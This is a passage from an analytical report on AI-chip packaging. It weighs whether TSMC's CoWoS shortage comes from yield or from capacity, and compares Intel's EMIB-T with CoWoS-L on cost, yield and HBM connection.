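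Counting packages exaggerates the problem, since a bigger package also does more computing. The 16 smaller interposers have a total area of about 53 reticles, the nine have 50 and the five have 48. A wafer therefore loses only about 10% of its useful area between 3.3 and 9.5 reticles, though that is still more than TSMC could recover by raising yield from 98% to 100%. The waste is serious at 14 reticles, where the interposers use only 28 reticles of area if a wafer fits two and 42 if it fits three. Yield and cost were also part of the reason Nvidia dropped a four-die package for Rubin Ultra that would have needed only 7.5 to 8 reticles, according to a Taiwanese report relayed by TrendForce in April 2026.

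Package size matters less when memory is the scarcest part, as it was by late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four big chip designers took 97% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of that year but only 84% of CoWoS capacity. During such a shortage, fitting more interposers on a wafer produces no extra accelerators. Yield still matters, because every failed package destroys HBM stacks that nobody can replace quickly. According to SemiWiki, Jun He said TSMC uses about 10 million HBM chips a quarter. If those are whole stacks, a 98% yield wastes 200,000 a quarter, enough for 25,000 B200s, and a 90% yield wastes a million.

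## Is TSMC short of yield or short of capacity?

The published numbers suggest that TSMC is short of capacity. If 98% of its large packages work, as the company says, a perfect process would give its customers only about 2% more of them. By most estimates, TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity during 2026, and it still could not meet demand. This argument is weaker because the 98% figure comes from TSMC.

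### What the 98% counts

On May 14, 2026, Yuan Li-pen, TSMC's vice president for business development, told a company symposium in Hsinchu that yields on 5.5-reticle CoWoS exceeded 98%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026). In August, Jun He gave the same figure for several customers' AI products and said some had reached 99%. On the October earnings call, Wei told investors that yields on packages of about five reticles were very good and that he thought no other company could make that size in volume, as 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会*.

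These are production yields, because He was describing products that TSMC makes in volume. They also apply to 5.5-reticle packages, whose production TSMC announced only this year. Smaller packages should be easier to make, so the 98% is more impressive than it would be for an older product like the H100.

It is less clear which failures the figure includes, because TrendForce's account of He's speech doesn't define yield. The term most naturally means assembly yield, which would leave out processor dies that failed on the wafer, stacks that the memory maker rejected and substrates that failed inspection. It would also leave out packages that pass TSMC's tests but fail later in a server. TSMC may stop counting at the finished module, before anyone solders it to a substrate.

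Suppose it does stop there, mounting on the substrate works 99% of the time, and system tests reject another 1%. About 96% of the units would then end up in working servers. The loss would be about 4%, twice the 2% implied by the headline figure, but still small compared with the shortage. He also spoke of "multiple" products, not all, so the yield of a design in its first months of production could be well below 98% without contradicting him.

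TSMC has an interest in quoting a high number, but Wei made his claim to investors, and executives who mislead investors risk lawsuits. An outside analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo, provides a partial check. By early May he had written that yield targets for 5.5-reticle CoWoS in 2026 started at around 98%, according to TrendForce's *Intel's EMIB Reportedly Gains Traction at Google, Meta* (2026). But this figure is a target, not a measured yield, and Kuo may have got it from TSMC or its suppliers.

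### Signs of yield trouble in 2026

There is little public evidence that TSMC is short of yield. The August claim came without a measurement, and trade reports mostly attribute the shortage to a lack of production lines. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026), for instance, attributes the shortages at Nvidia and other AI chip companies to tight supplies of advanced wafers and CoWoS. The one report that does point to yield is about the abandoned four-die Rubin Ultra, a package that would have been well above the size TSMC now makes in volume.

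TSMC's accounts can't show whether it is short of yield or short of capacity. Its gross margin rose to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), then slipped to 66.4% in the third. The chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, attributed the fall mainly to the start of 2-nanometre production. But packaging brings in only a little over 10% of TSMC's revenue, or about $4 billion of the second quarter's $40.2 billion. If TSMC had to redo a tenth of that work at its own expense, the cost would be at most $400 million, about one percentage point of margin. Other changes could easily hide a loss of that size, and the cost of scrapped memory would mostly appear in customers' accounts.

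### How many wafers TSMC can package

Published monthly wafer counts come from equipment makers, banks and the trade press. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) has the fullest series. It is a Chinese financial portal's summary of a DIGITIMES report that quotes equipment makers. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that the bank Mizuho has raised its estimate for 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives a figure for 2028, taken from another TechNews report.

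| Period | CoWoS wafers a month | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 30,000 | Equipment makers |
| 2025 | 70,000 | Equipment makers |
| End of 2026 | Over 130,000 (first plan 110,000) | Equipment makers |
| 2026 | 140,000 (earlier estimate 120,000) | Mizuho |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Equipment makers |
| End of 2027 | 240,000 to 260,000 | Market optimists |
| 2028 | 260,000 | TechNews, via AsiaAI.FYI |

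These estimates fit what TSMC says about its growth. Jun He said capacity had nearly doubled each year for three years, and TVBS reports that TSMC expects growth of more than 80% a year over the next several years. Going from 70,000 wafers to 130,000 is an 86% increase. Two years of 80% growth from 70,000 would give about 227,000 at the end of 2027, between the cautious and optimistic estimates. The agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because many of these figures probably come from the same few equipment suppliers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributed the 2027 number to "market chatter".

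Yield would also have to be very low to explain the shortage. The planned expansion from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 would raise output by 54%. For better yield alone to produce the same increase, current yield would have to be 65% or less. Neither TSMC nor Kuo has described yields anywhere near that low for current products.

TSMC's executives don't quite agree about the size of the shortage. Less than four weeks after Wei said that packaging was limiting customers' growth, Jun He said that TSMC had nearly caught up with demand. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still reported a CoWoS shortage in mid-September, which suggests that Jun He was too optimistic or that demand had grown again.

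A shortage tends to look worse in order books than it is. Wei joked in July that every customer tells him the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Companies that fear a shortage ask for more than they will use, and several of them may be planning for the same sale. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate and checks construction progress at its customers' data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage. A fully booked line shows that customers want more than TSMC can make, but not how much more.

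### From wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators that a given number of wafers can produce depends heavily on package size. The next table uses a 98% yield and the square layouts from the cost section, which fit 16, nine or five interposers on a wafer.

| Wafers a month | Packages at 3.3 reticles | At 5.5 reticles | At 9.5 reticles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 1.10 million | 0.62 million | 0.34 million |
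| 130,000 | 2.04 million | 1.15 million | 0.64 million |
| 200,000 | 3.14 million | 1.76 million | 0.98 million |
| 260,000 | 4.08 million | 2.29 million | 1.27 million |

These are upper limits. They assume that the lines never stop and that every wafer carries accelerators, but some carry server processors and network chips. Server processors are taking a growing share of the wafers. Mizuho raised its capacity estimate because of them, and Morgan Stanley expects them to increase AMD's share of CoWoS in 2027 at Nvidia's expense (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

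Larger packages can absorb almost all of TSMC's expansion. TSMC could make 1.10 million 3.3-reticle packages a month from 70,000 wafers, or 1.15 million 5.5-reticle packages from 130,000 wafers. Wafer capacity would grow by 86%, but the number of packages would grow by less than 5%. Customers would still benefit because the larger packages would have about 74% more room for chips in total, but a company that counts accelerators would see little increase. In practice TSMC makes a mix of sizes, so the real effect is smaller.

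Yield has a modest effect by comparison. At 130,000 wafers a month and 5.5 reticles per package, TSMC would lose about 94,000 packages a month if yield fell from 98% to 90%. It could replace them with about 11,600 more wafers at the same 90% yield, just under a fifth of the capacity it is thought to have added in 2026. The destroyed memory would be a bigger problem than the lost output. Packages of this size hold up to 12 HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware, so the same fall could destroy more than a million extra stacks a month.

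### Wafers, memory and testers

Wafers are in short supply as well as packaging. On the July call, an analyst from Deutsche Bank suggested that demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below, TSMC's most advanced processes, was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked whether the true gap was larger. Wei would not give a number but called it "a very big gap". Chen's September report also describes shortages of 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers, alongside CoWoS.

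Even so, packaging was probably in shorter supply than wafers in the summer of 2026, at least for some customers. Wei's argument that Intel's packaging helps TSMC sell more wafers makes sense only if some customers could get wafers but had nowhere to package them. In August, TrendForce relayed an account from the Taiwanese press that packaging had struggled to keep pace with wafer output.

Wafers could replace packaging as TSMC's main limit in 2027, because TSMC can add packaging lines faster than it can build wafer plants. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. TSMC's next 3-nanometre plants are due to start production in the first half of 2027 in Tainan and in the third quarter in Arizona. In October Wei announced another Tainan plant, which will not start until the first half of 2028. If wafers become the main limit, Intel will have less opportunity to win packaging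 orders, since customers without processor dies will have nothing for it to package.

HBM supply may already be a tighter limit than TSMC's packaging yield or capacity. In late 2025, the four largest chip designers took nearly all of the world's HBM but a smaller share of CoWoS, according to the Epoch AI figures in the previous section. In August, Jun He named memory and substrates as main bottlenecks, and he expects both to stay in short supply for the next few years.

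If TSMC filled its planned 130,000 wafers a month with 5.5-reticle packages, each carrying 12 HBM stacks, it would need about 42 million stacks a quarter. One estimate puts its HBM use at around 10 million chips a quarter. That figure may predate much of the expansion, and many packages carry fewer stacks or none. But the gap is large enough to suggest that TSMC could not fill all its planned lines with memory-heavy products unless memory makers also expanded quickly.

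In July, Wei mentioned a less familiar shortage, that of machines to test finished chips. He said some customers' products now need much more testing, so TSMC has had to put more of its budget into testers. Waiting for a tester can delay a package just as waiting for an assembly slot can, and people outside the company may not be able to tell which caused the delay.

### More CoWoS lines

TSMC is responding mainly by building more capacity. In July it raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 10% to 20% of that, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion, going to packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. Wei said the 10% to 20% range is wide because TSMC moves money to whichever tools are holding up production. He would not tell an analyst how much goes to packaging alone.

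Jun He said in August that TSMC has ten advanced packaging sites. The company is building 13 more plants in Taiwan over the next several years, some for advanced wafers and some for packaging. In July it also announced another $100 billion for Arizona, part of it for packaging plants. Wei gave no firm schedule, saying only that TSMC would move as fast as it could and that the timing depended on the market. Some wafers made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to AsiaAI.FYI.

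In the short run, equipment limits how fast TSMC can add capacity. On July 10 Chen reported that TSMC had not yet divided its 2027 equipment orders among suppliers. A machine ordered in August would arrive between March and May 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would then have to install it and prove that it works. The suppliers worried that they would miss their delivery dates. Six days later Huang told investors that TSMC saw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. By October he acknowledged that equipment was tight but said TSMC had prepared for this with its suppliers well in advance. The forecast of 200,000 wafers for 2027 is therefore probably closer to TSMC's capacity at the end of the year than at the beginning.

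Wei also sounded less generous towards rivals in October. He said TSMC did not intend to leave business opportunities to others and wanted to win every one it could. He was speaking about capacity in general, just after describing new wafer plants, so this doesn't withdraw his July welcome for Intel's packaging. But it gives reason to doubt that TSMC will leave packaging to other companies once it has enough capacity. His July praise was also weaker than some reports made it sound. Wei said Intel's technology looked good "according to the newspaper", which is weaker support than a test by TSMC would be.

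### What ASE, Amkor and Samsung can take on

Outsourcing can help sooner than new buildings can. TSMC's assembly partners were already expanding in July, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). By September, Nvidia and the large cloud companies were also looking to Amkor and the foundry UMC for capacity, according to AsiaAI.FYI.

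The easiest work for TSMC to outsource is the last part of CoWoS, which is soldering the finished module to its substrate, adding the lid and testing the package. ASE and Amkor do similar work for other chips. Outsourcing this step frees space and testers at TSMC but doesn't produce any more modules. To make more modules, an outside company also has to attach the dies and HBM, and it needs a supply of interposers. That need probably explains UMC's part in the arrangement.

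ASE's third-quarter revenue rose 44.8% from a year earlier to NT$244 billion, about half of it from packaging, according to EconoTimes' *ASE Technology Q3 Revenue Rises 44.8% as Packaging Accounts for About Half* (2026). But ASE packages everything from phone chips to accelerators, so its revenue growth can't be converted into a number of CoWoS wafers. ASE has also said that it could assemble and test packages for customers who choose Intel's EMIB-T, so Intel and TSMC may end up competing for its capacity.

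Samsung makes HBM, runs a foundry and packages chips, so on paper it looks like the strongest alternative. By June its memory and foundry businesses were regaining ground, but advanced packaging, the weakest of the three, still lagged, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung's packaging gap clouds chip comeback as TSMC, Intel push ahead*, which cites industry sources and Korean media. A customer who wants to leave TSMC's queue in 2026 is unlikely to find room for large volumes at Samsung, which is part of the reason Intel's offer is attractive.

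### Panels instead of wafers

TSMC is also developing CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate), which builds the wiring layer on a large rectangular panel instead of a round wafer. Rapidus also plans to use this approach. By June TSMC had obtained the materials and begun testing the production line and its tools, according to TechNews' *供應鏈已提供產品與耗材，台積電 CoPoS 先進封裝進入核心測試階段* (2026).

Panels will come too late for the present shortage. Wei told shareholders on June 4 that CoPoS would reach volume production in two years at the earliest, as reported in DIGITIMES's *魏哲家3金句* (2026). That means mid-2028 or later. In July, answering a question about glass and other new packaging materials, he said TSMC's lower-cost alternative to CoWoS needed about another year to mature before customers could use it in production. The two statements are compatible if he was allowing a further year to increase output.

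TSMC also does not present panels as a general replacement for CoWoS. It has said that panels won't take over the largest AI processors any time soon, because wafer-based packaging can still grow to hold as many as 58 large dies (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*). In October Wei described CoPoS mainly as a way to control costs.

CoPoS could also bring a new yield problem. CNA's *台積電攻CoPoS先進封裝 玻璃核心基板量產良率成關鍵* (2026) identifies the production yield of glass-core substrates as a key question for the technology. These substrates have a sheet of glass in the middle, and Taiwanese suppliers are still developing ways to make them. TSMC would be exchanging a process with a 98% yield for one that wastes less material but has no record in volume production.

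### Yield and the next package size

Yield is more likely to become a problem when TSMC moves to larger packages. A 98% yield on a 5.5-reticle package with four processor dies and 12 HBM stacks implies that each of the 16 placements succeeds about 99.87% of the time, if placement is the only source of failure. The 14-reticle package planned for 2028 will have around 30 parts, so its yield would be about 96% at the same success rate, or about 95% if failures instead rise in proportion to area.

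The drop from 98% to 95% would waste about four times as much memory per 100 packages. At 98%, two packages fail and 24 HBM stacks are lost, while at 95%, five of the larger packages fail and 100 stacks are lost. The estimate is generous to TSMC because it assumes that the new size works as well from the first day as the present one does now. Larger packages also warp more, so the success rate of each placement may well fall.

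TSMC will also have less time to learn, because it has cut the development of each CoWoS generation from about two years to one, Jun He said in August. Shortages are also leading customers to buy parts from more suppliers, and these parts expand and bend differently, which makes the process harder to control. TSMC's response is to finalize the conditions for validation a year before mass production and to involve equipment makers, material suppliers and system builders earlier. Shah's phrase "yield risk" describes these coming products better than the ones TSMC is shipping now.

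Poor yield on a new package would also worsen the capacity shortage. If TSMC started a new size at 80% yield, it would need about 23% more wafers to deliver as many good packages as at 98%. Those wafers would have to run on lines that other customers also want to use. A company waiting for an older, smaller package would see a longer queue, but not the poor yield on the new package that caused it.

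## How does Intel's EMIB-T connect HBM?

Intel's EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge) connects chips through small silicon bridges inside the substrate, under the places where two chips meet. The chips sit directly on the substrate, without an interposer. EMIB-T, the version Intel offers for HBM4, also sends power up through the bridges.

### Building the package

Intel makes the bridges on silicon wafers, adding layers of fine copper wiring but no transistors, then cuts the wafers into small rectangles. One bridge Intel has tested measures 3 by 18 millimetres, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Small rectangles fit a round wafer well. In *Intel Foundry’s Advanced Packaging Innovations Lead the Industry*, Gardner, who runs Intel's packaging and test business, says about 90% of a bridge wafer is usable.

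The substrate is made as part of a large rectangular panel. The manufacturer builds up layers of insulating film and copper on a stiff core, forms a shallow cavity near the top for each bridge and sets the bridge into it. In EMIB-T, power enters through the underside of the bridge, so contacts there must also connect to the wiring below. The manufacturer then presses more insulating film over the bridge, drills narrow holes down to its top contacts, fills the holes with copper and forms pads for the chips. Finally, it cuts the panel into separate substrates.

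Intel attaches the processor dies and HBM stacks last. The edge of a processor die covers one side of a bridge, and the edge of an HBM stack covers the other. A signal leaves the processor through a microbump, passes down into the bridge, crosses a few millimetres of fine wiring and comes up into the memory. Away from the bridges, the chips have larger bumps that connect to the substrate's ordinary wiring. One of Intel's test packages had bumps at spacings of 110, 55 and 36 micrometres.

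Intel's first EMIB-T product for a customer measures about 120 millimetres on a side. It has a compute die in the middle, surrounded by input/output chips and HBM, with more than 20 bridges underneath, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026).

### What Intel saves without an interposer

EMIB needs very little silicon beyond the chips. If all 20 bridges were the size of the one Intel tested, they would cover 1,080 square millimetres, not much more than one reticle. A wafer with 90% of its area in use would provide about 1,180 bridges, enough for 59 packages. The same wafer would hold only five silicon interposers, each the size of 9.5 reticles.

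Gardner says that interposers larger than eight reticles can use as little as 60% of a wafer. Similarly, in the square layouts used earlier, five 9.5-reticle interposers cover 58% of a wafer, but even 3.3-reticle interposers cover only 64%. Most of EMIB's advantage therefore comes from needing less silicon rather than from wasting less at the wafer's edge.

CoWoS-L also uses small bridges, so Intel's silicon savings over it are much smaller. Gardner acknowledges that TSMC can make those bridges efficiently. The remaining difference is that TSMC builds a full-size organic interposer around the bridges and then mounts it on a substrate (권, 2026, *AI 반도체 패키징 난이도↑...인텔 EMIB· TSMC CoWoS 경쟁 재점화*), while Intel skips both steps.

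Intel also avoids some of the risk to finished chips because EMIB's wiring is complete before any chips are attached, whereas TSMC still has to finish the interposer afterwards. If testing finds a bad bridge at that stage, Intel loses only the substrate.

### What becomes harder in the substrate

The substrate has to do more in return. At a briefing on December 4, 2026, Intel's packaging chief, Seok-Hee Lee, named three main difficulties with large packages: warpage, predicting how much the insulating layers shrink as they build up, and the reliability of the microbump joints (李, 2026, *英特尔称已完成三大HBM厂商认证，9倍光罩封装启动生产*).

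Shrinkage matters because very small bumps on the chip must meet pads on an organic board, which expands much more than silicon. If a die 26 millimetres wide, the width of a full reticle, and its substrate both warmed from 25°C to 250°C and expanded freely at the rates MediaTek gives, the pads at the edge of the die would move about 32 micrometres relative to its bumps. With bumps spaced 36 micrometres apart, that is almost the full distance from one to the next. Designers can draw the pads slightly closer together to compensate, but only if they can predict the movement accurately. Heating the substrate less during bonding also helps. In 2025 Intel described a new thermal bonding technique meant to improve yield and allow finer connections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details new advanced packaging breakthroughs*.

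Each extra bridge is another part that the substrate maker can place incorrectly. If, for example, the maker embedded each bridge successfully 99.5% of the time and failures were independent, about 90% of substrates with 20 bridges would be good, but only about 37% of those with 200. Intel is developing a 240-millimetre package with more than 200 bridges, so it would need a far higher success rate per bridge than in this example. Ahmad and colleagues saw a sample package of that size at ECTC 2026 and described its warpage as severe.

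Fewer substrates also fit on each panel as they get larger. Intel calls the 240-millimetre package a "quarter-panel" design, which implies a panel about 500 millimetres on a side. Such a panel has room for 36 packages that are 80 millimetres on a side, or 16 that are 120 millimetres. Both sizes use most of the panel, but one ruined 120-millimetre substrate wastes as much area as 2.25 of the smaller ones.

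### EMIB, EMIB-M and EMIB-T

Ordinary EMIB carries only signals between neighbouring chips. Intel has mass-produced it since 2017 and used it to connect an earlier generation of HBM in the Data Center GPU Max. Of the two newer versions, EMIB-M adds capacitors to the bridge, each made of thin metal plates separated by an insulator, and EMIB-T adds TSVs to carry power.

EMIB-T bridges for HBM have both capacitors and TSVs, which solve different electrical problems. When many memory lines switch at once, the voltage dips briefly. A capacitor close to the circuits holds a small reserve of charge that fills in the dip. TSVs reduce the steady voltage loss that occurs when current flows through a long, thin conductor.

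HBM4 needs the vertical path because the processor circuits that send and receive memory signals lie along the edge of the die, directly above the bridge. In ordinary EMIB, power can't come up through the bridge, so it rises through the substrate nearby and spreads sideways to those circuits. HBM4 has twice as many data lines as HBM3, so if each line drew the same current as before, the voltage lost along that sideways route would double.

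HBM4's interface also needs extra supply voltages. Their wiring takes space from the signals, which then have to run closer together and interfere with one another more. Sending power straight up through the bridge shortens the power's route, and a mesh of wiring inside the bridge distributes the power to the circuits above. These features make the bridge more complicated to manufacture. A cross-section Intel showed had ten metal layers, only four of them for routing signals.

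### Intel's results at ECTC 2026

Intel presented results from physical test packages alongside results from computer simulations. Ahmad and colleagues report these figures.

| Feature | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bump spacing of 35–36 micrometres | Validated on a package with two reticles of silicon | Built and tested |
| Bump spacing of 25 micrometres | Two one-reticle dies joined by one bridge | Built, still in testing |
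| Steady voltage loss | 68–80% lower than in ordinary EMIB | Intel's claim, basis not given |
| Resistance to rapid changes in current (AC impedance) | More than 82% lower with capacitors in the bridge | Intel's claim, basis not given |
| HBM4E at 12 gigabits per second per line | Signal readable for about 67% of each bit's time slot | Simulated |
| HBM4E at 12.8 to 16 gigabits per second | Signal readable for more than 60% of the slot | Simulated |

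The results on bump spacing are the firmest. Intel's current Granite Rapids server processors use a spacing of 45 micrometres. Reducing it to 35 fits about 65% more bumps into the same area, and 25 would fit more than three times as many as 45. The tighter spacing should mostly benefit links between processor dies, because the memory standard fixes the positions of the contacts on an ordinary HBM stack.

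Intel demonstrated the finer spacings on much smaller packages than the one it is now starting to make. In July, it was still extending its validation of the 36-micrometre spacing from two reticles of silicon to 4.5, and hoped to finish by the end of the year. The first 120-millimetre product, with nine reticles of silicon, therefore probably has wider spacing, although the abstract of Intel's paper, quoted in *Intel EMIB-T Breaks Past Existing AI & HPC Scaling Limits* (Mujtaba, 2026), mentions a 25-micrometre spacing and 120-millimetre packages in the same sentence.

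The reduction in voltage loss would be very useful if it holds in real products. A loss of 50 millivolts, for example, would fall to between 10 and 16 millivolts. HBM4's signalling circuits run on less than one volt, so a few tens of millivolts can determine whether they read a bit correctly.

In the HBM4E simulations, the percentages understate the difficulty of the faster speeds because each bit lasts less time. At 12 gigabits per second, each bit lasts 83 picoseconds, and 67% of that is about 56 picoseconds. At 16 gigabits per second, each bit lasts 62.5 picoseconds, and 60% of that is about 38. A small correcting circuit in the receiver raised the 12-gigabit figure to about 72.5%. Intel also ran the longest connections mostly through less crowded parts of the bridge to keep the worst signals from limiting the whole interface.

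At 12 gigabits per second per line, a stack with 2,048 data lines would deliver about 3.1 terabytes per second, roughly 50% more than HBM4 at 8 gigabits per second. The simulations support the wiring design, but they can't show how many real bridges will perform that well after assembly, given small manufacturing variations.

### Comparing EMIB-T with CoWoS-L

EMIB-T and CoWoS-L both connect neighbouring chips through silicon bridges with fine wiring, so neither has an obvious advantage in connecting HBM. They differ more between the bridges, where CoWoS-L has an organic interposer with finer wiring than a normal substrate. EMIB-T uses the substrate's own wiring there, which is cheaper but gives designers fewer routes for signals that don't run between neighbouring chips.

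Ahmad and colleagues rate EMIB-T highly but still put TSMC ahead on several points, mostly to do with power. TSMC already builds in deep-trench capacitors, which store more charge by extending down into the silicon. It is also further along with voltage regulators inside the package and with bridges that contain transistors. Intel plans similar features. Its present bridge capacitors provide 500 nanofarads per square millimetre, and it has described a version that would exceed 2,500, but Ahmad and colleagues had not seen it in any shipping product.

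EMIB-T's power path mainly fixes a weakness of earlier EMIB. TSMC's CoWoS-L already has copper posts that carry power down to the substrate, and Intel's 68–80% figure compares EMIB-T with ordinary EMIB, not with anything TSMC makes.

TSMC's CoWoS-L is also much more mature than EMIB-T. TSMC has made it in volume since Blackwell. In May, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo described EMIB-T as still under development (Kuo (2026), in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*), and Intel had only started its first production batches by December.

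### Package sizes and the two ways of counting reticles

Intel and TSMC both give package sizes in reticles, but they measure different areas. Intel counts the silicon the package carries. The abstract of its ECTC paper refers to "more than 9x reticles of compute and memory silicon content". TSMC counts the area of the interposer, including the gaps between chips and the margins around them.

TSMC's method gives a larger reticle count for the same set of chips. If chips cover 85% of an interposer, nine reticles of silicon would need an interposer of about 10.6 reticles, and TSMC's planned 14-reticle interposer would carry about 11.9 reticles of silicon. On that assumption, Intel's 2028 target of more than 12 reticles is roughly equivalent to TSMC's 14.

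Some reticle counts use a third measure, the area of the whole package. Ahmad and colleagues describe the 240-millimetre test package as equivalent to about 67 reticles, while Intel counts just over 40 for a package of that size.

| Year | Intel EMIB-T, silicon carried | TSMC CoWoS, interposer area |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 9 reticles, up to 12 HBM stacks | 5.5 reticles, up to 12 HBM stacks |
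| 2027 | Higher volume planned | 9.5 reticles, 12 or more HBM stacks |
| 2028 | More than 12 reticles, at least 16 HBM stacks | 14 reticles, about 20 HBM stacks |
| Later | More than 40 reticles | Larger than 14 reticles, 24 HBM stacks (2029) |

Intel's 2026 package is larger than TSMC's by any measure, but it may not hold more memory. TechPowerUp reported in 2025 that Intel's planned 120-millimetre package would hold at most 12 memory stacks, and TSMC's 5.5-reticle package can also hold 12. The extra room would go to processors and input/output chips.

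Published figures for Intel's 2028 package differ. Gardner gives 16 or more stacks and at least 30 bridges. Mujtaba, in *Intel’s EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough*, gives more than 24 stacks and more than 38 bridges, on a package of at least 120 by 180 millimetres. Gardner's numbers are minimums, so both could be right, but a customer who needs 24 stacks can't assume the package will hold them. The 240-millimetre package has no planned date, and 권 (2026), in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*, describes it as a long-term goal.

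### How much cheaper EMIB might be

According to Tom's Hardware, the brokerage Bernstein estimates that EMIB packaging costs in the low hundreds of dollars per chip, roughly $700 less than the $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on an accelerator like Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI's estimate of $1,100 for packaging a B200 suggests that Bernstein's CoWoS figure is about right. There is less evidence to check the EMIB figure against, and the saving depends heavily on what that figure includes, since a substrate with 20 embedded bridges costs more than the simpler one beneath a CoWoS module.

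Poor assembly yield could cancel the saving. One estimate puts the HBM in a Rubin accelerator at $5,300. Assuming the processor dies cost another $1,000, CoWoS has a 98% yield and EMIB-T saves $700 per package, EMIB-T is cheaper only if its assembly yield stays above about 88%. The saving matters less as memory becomes more expensive. If HBM4 reaches the price Bernstein expects by 2027, the memory would cost about $15,300 and the threshold would rise to 94%.

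A saving of $700 is also only about 2% of the B200's selling price. It would appeal more to a company that builds a cheaper chip for its own data centres. For most buyers in a shortage, earlier delivery of the package probably matters more than a lower price.

### Moving a design from CoWoS to EMIB-T

Gardner says customers can bring designs to Intel "without major modifications". This is plausible for the circuits inside the processor, but less so for the outside of the die.

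A die made for CoWoS has fine microbumps across its whole underside because an interposer lies beneath all of it, while an EMIB die has them only above the bridges. If the bumps elsewhere are 110 micrometres apart, they provide about a ninth as many connections per square millimetre as bumps 36 micrometres apart. To move a die from CoWoS to EMIB, the designer must therefore draw a new bump pattern and usually change the top metal layers that lead to it, which means new masks. Any circuit that needs a dense connection has to sit at an edge with a bridge under it, so a design with its memory circuits elsewhere would need much deeper changes.

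Adapting a CoWoS processor design to EMIB-T is easier than adapting it to ordinary EMIB. A processor designed for CoWoS receives power for its memory circuits from directly below. The TSVs in the EMIB-T bridge can still deliver power that way, so the designer may be able to keep that part of the processor largely unchanged. Intel says EMIB-T can ease the reuse of circuit blocks from other packaging designs.

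The customer also needs a new substrate with its own bridge layout, and has to simulate the signals, power, heat and warpage again before test packages are made. Standard HBM stacks don't need redesigning. Intel says it has validated HBM from all three major makers for its nine-reticle packages, but GeekRadar notes that switching to a different memory part in a finished product still requires new electrical and thermal checks. A company with a CoWoS chip already in production can't simply send its spare dies to Intel when TSMC is full, so it has to choose EMIB-T well before it needs the packages.

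### Z-angle memory and cross-batch memory

Shah's other two Intel technologies, ZAM and XBM, are new kinds of memory and would not help anyone package HBM.

Z-angle memory (ZAM) is stacked memory that SAIMEMORY, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank, is developing with Intel. SAIMEMORY leads the work to bring it to market, while Intel contributes technology and helps set standards, according to insideHPC's *Intel and SoftBank Subsidiary Collaborate on Memory for AI and HPC* (2026). The design bonds nine layers together, with about 3 micrometres of silicon between them. The reported target is about twice the bandwidth of HBM4 from the same area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel patent reveals new XBM memory architecture*.

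News reports give slightly different dates for ZAM, mainly because SoftBank's financial year ends in March. SoftBank (2026) plans prototypes in the year to March 2028 and a commercial product in its 2029 financial year, which runs from April 2029 to March 2030.

Cross-batch memory (XBM) is much less certain, since it comes from an Intel patent application published in July 2026 and Intel has announced no product or schedule. XBM would build its memory cells in the wiring layers above the base silicon, rather than in the silicon itself as ordinary memory chips do. It would also replace HBM's thousands of slower data lines with fewer, faster ones, running at 32 gigatransfers per second over a standard chip-to-chip link called UCIe. Intel argues that this would make the memory cheaper to package because it wouldn't need a silicon interposer.

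Each XBM chip would hold about 1.5 gigabytes, so a stack of 16 would hold 24 gigabytes, the same as each HBM stack on a B200 but less than the 36 gigabytes per stack on Rubin. The design includes spare memory and repair circuits so a manufacturer could fix some defects after assembling the stack. But no one has shown that memory cells of this kind can be mass-produced, and the data link already runs at the top speed of the current standard. TrendForce reports that XBM is expected to reach the market after 2030.

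## Can Intel make EMIB-T packages at good yield and in volume?

By early December 2026 Intel had started its first EMIB-T production batches but had not published a yield for them. Outside reports suggest that assembly succeeds on about nine in ten test builds, but that only about half of the substrates are usable. If those numbers are roughly right, Intel can ship some packages in 2027, but yield losses would cancel most or all of EMIB's expected cost advantage. Large volumes look more likely in 2028.

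### What each yield figure measures

In the spring, the technology site Wccftech reported that EMIB had reached a yield of 90%. TrendForce reported in May that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo had described this as a "technology validation yield" for EMIB-T, meaning it came from test builds. In August, Wccftech wrote that EMIB-T package yields were approaching 90%, so either Intel had made little progress over the summer or the site was repeating an old number. Wccftech also named substrate yield separately as the main bottleneck, so the 90% probably covers assembly on substrates that had already passed inspection.

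In August, Unimicron, a Taiwanese substrate maker, was working towards an initial substrate yield target of about 50%, according to the financial site MoneyDJ. On October 13, Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, put the yield of EMIB substrates at 45–50%, as reported in 金融界's *广发证券：谷歌(GOOG.US)TPU v9进度略有延迟 迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)ASIC供应链地位稳固* (2026). Pu believed suppliers had found the root cause of the problem and that the yield should start to rise again.

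| Figure | What it measures | Stage | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
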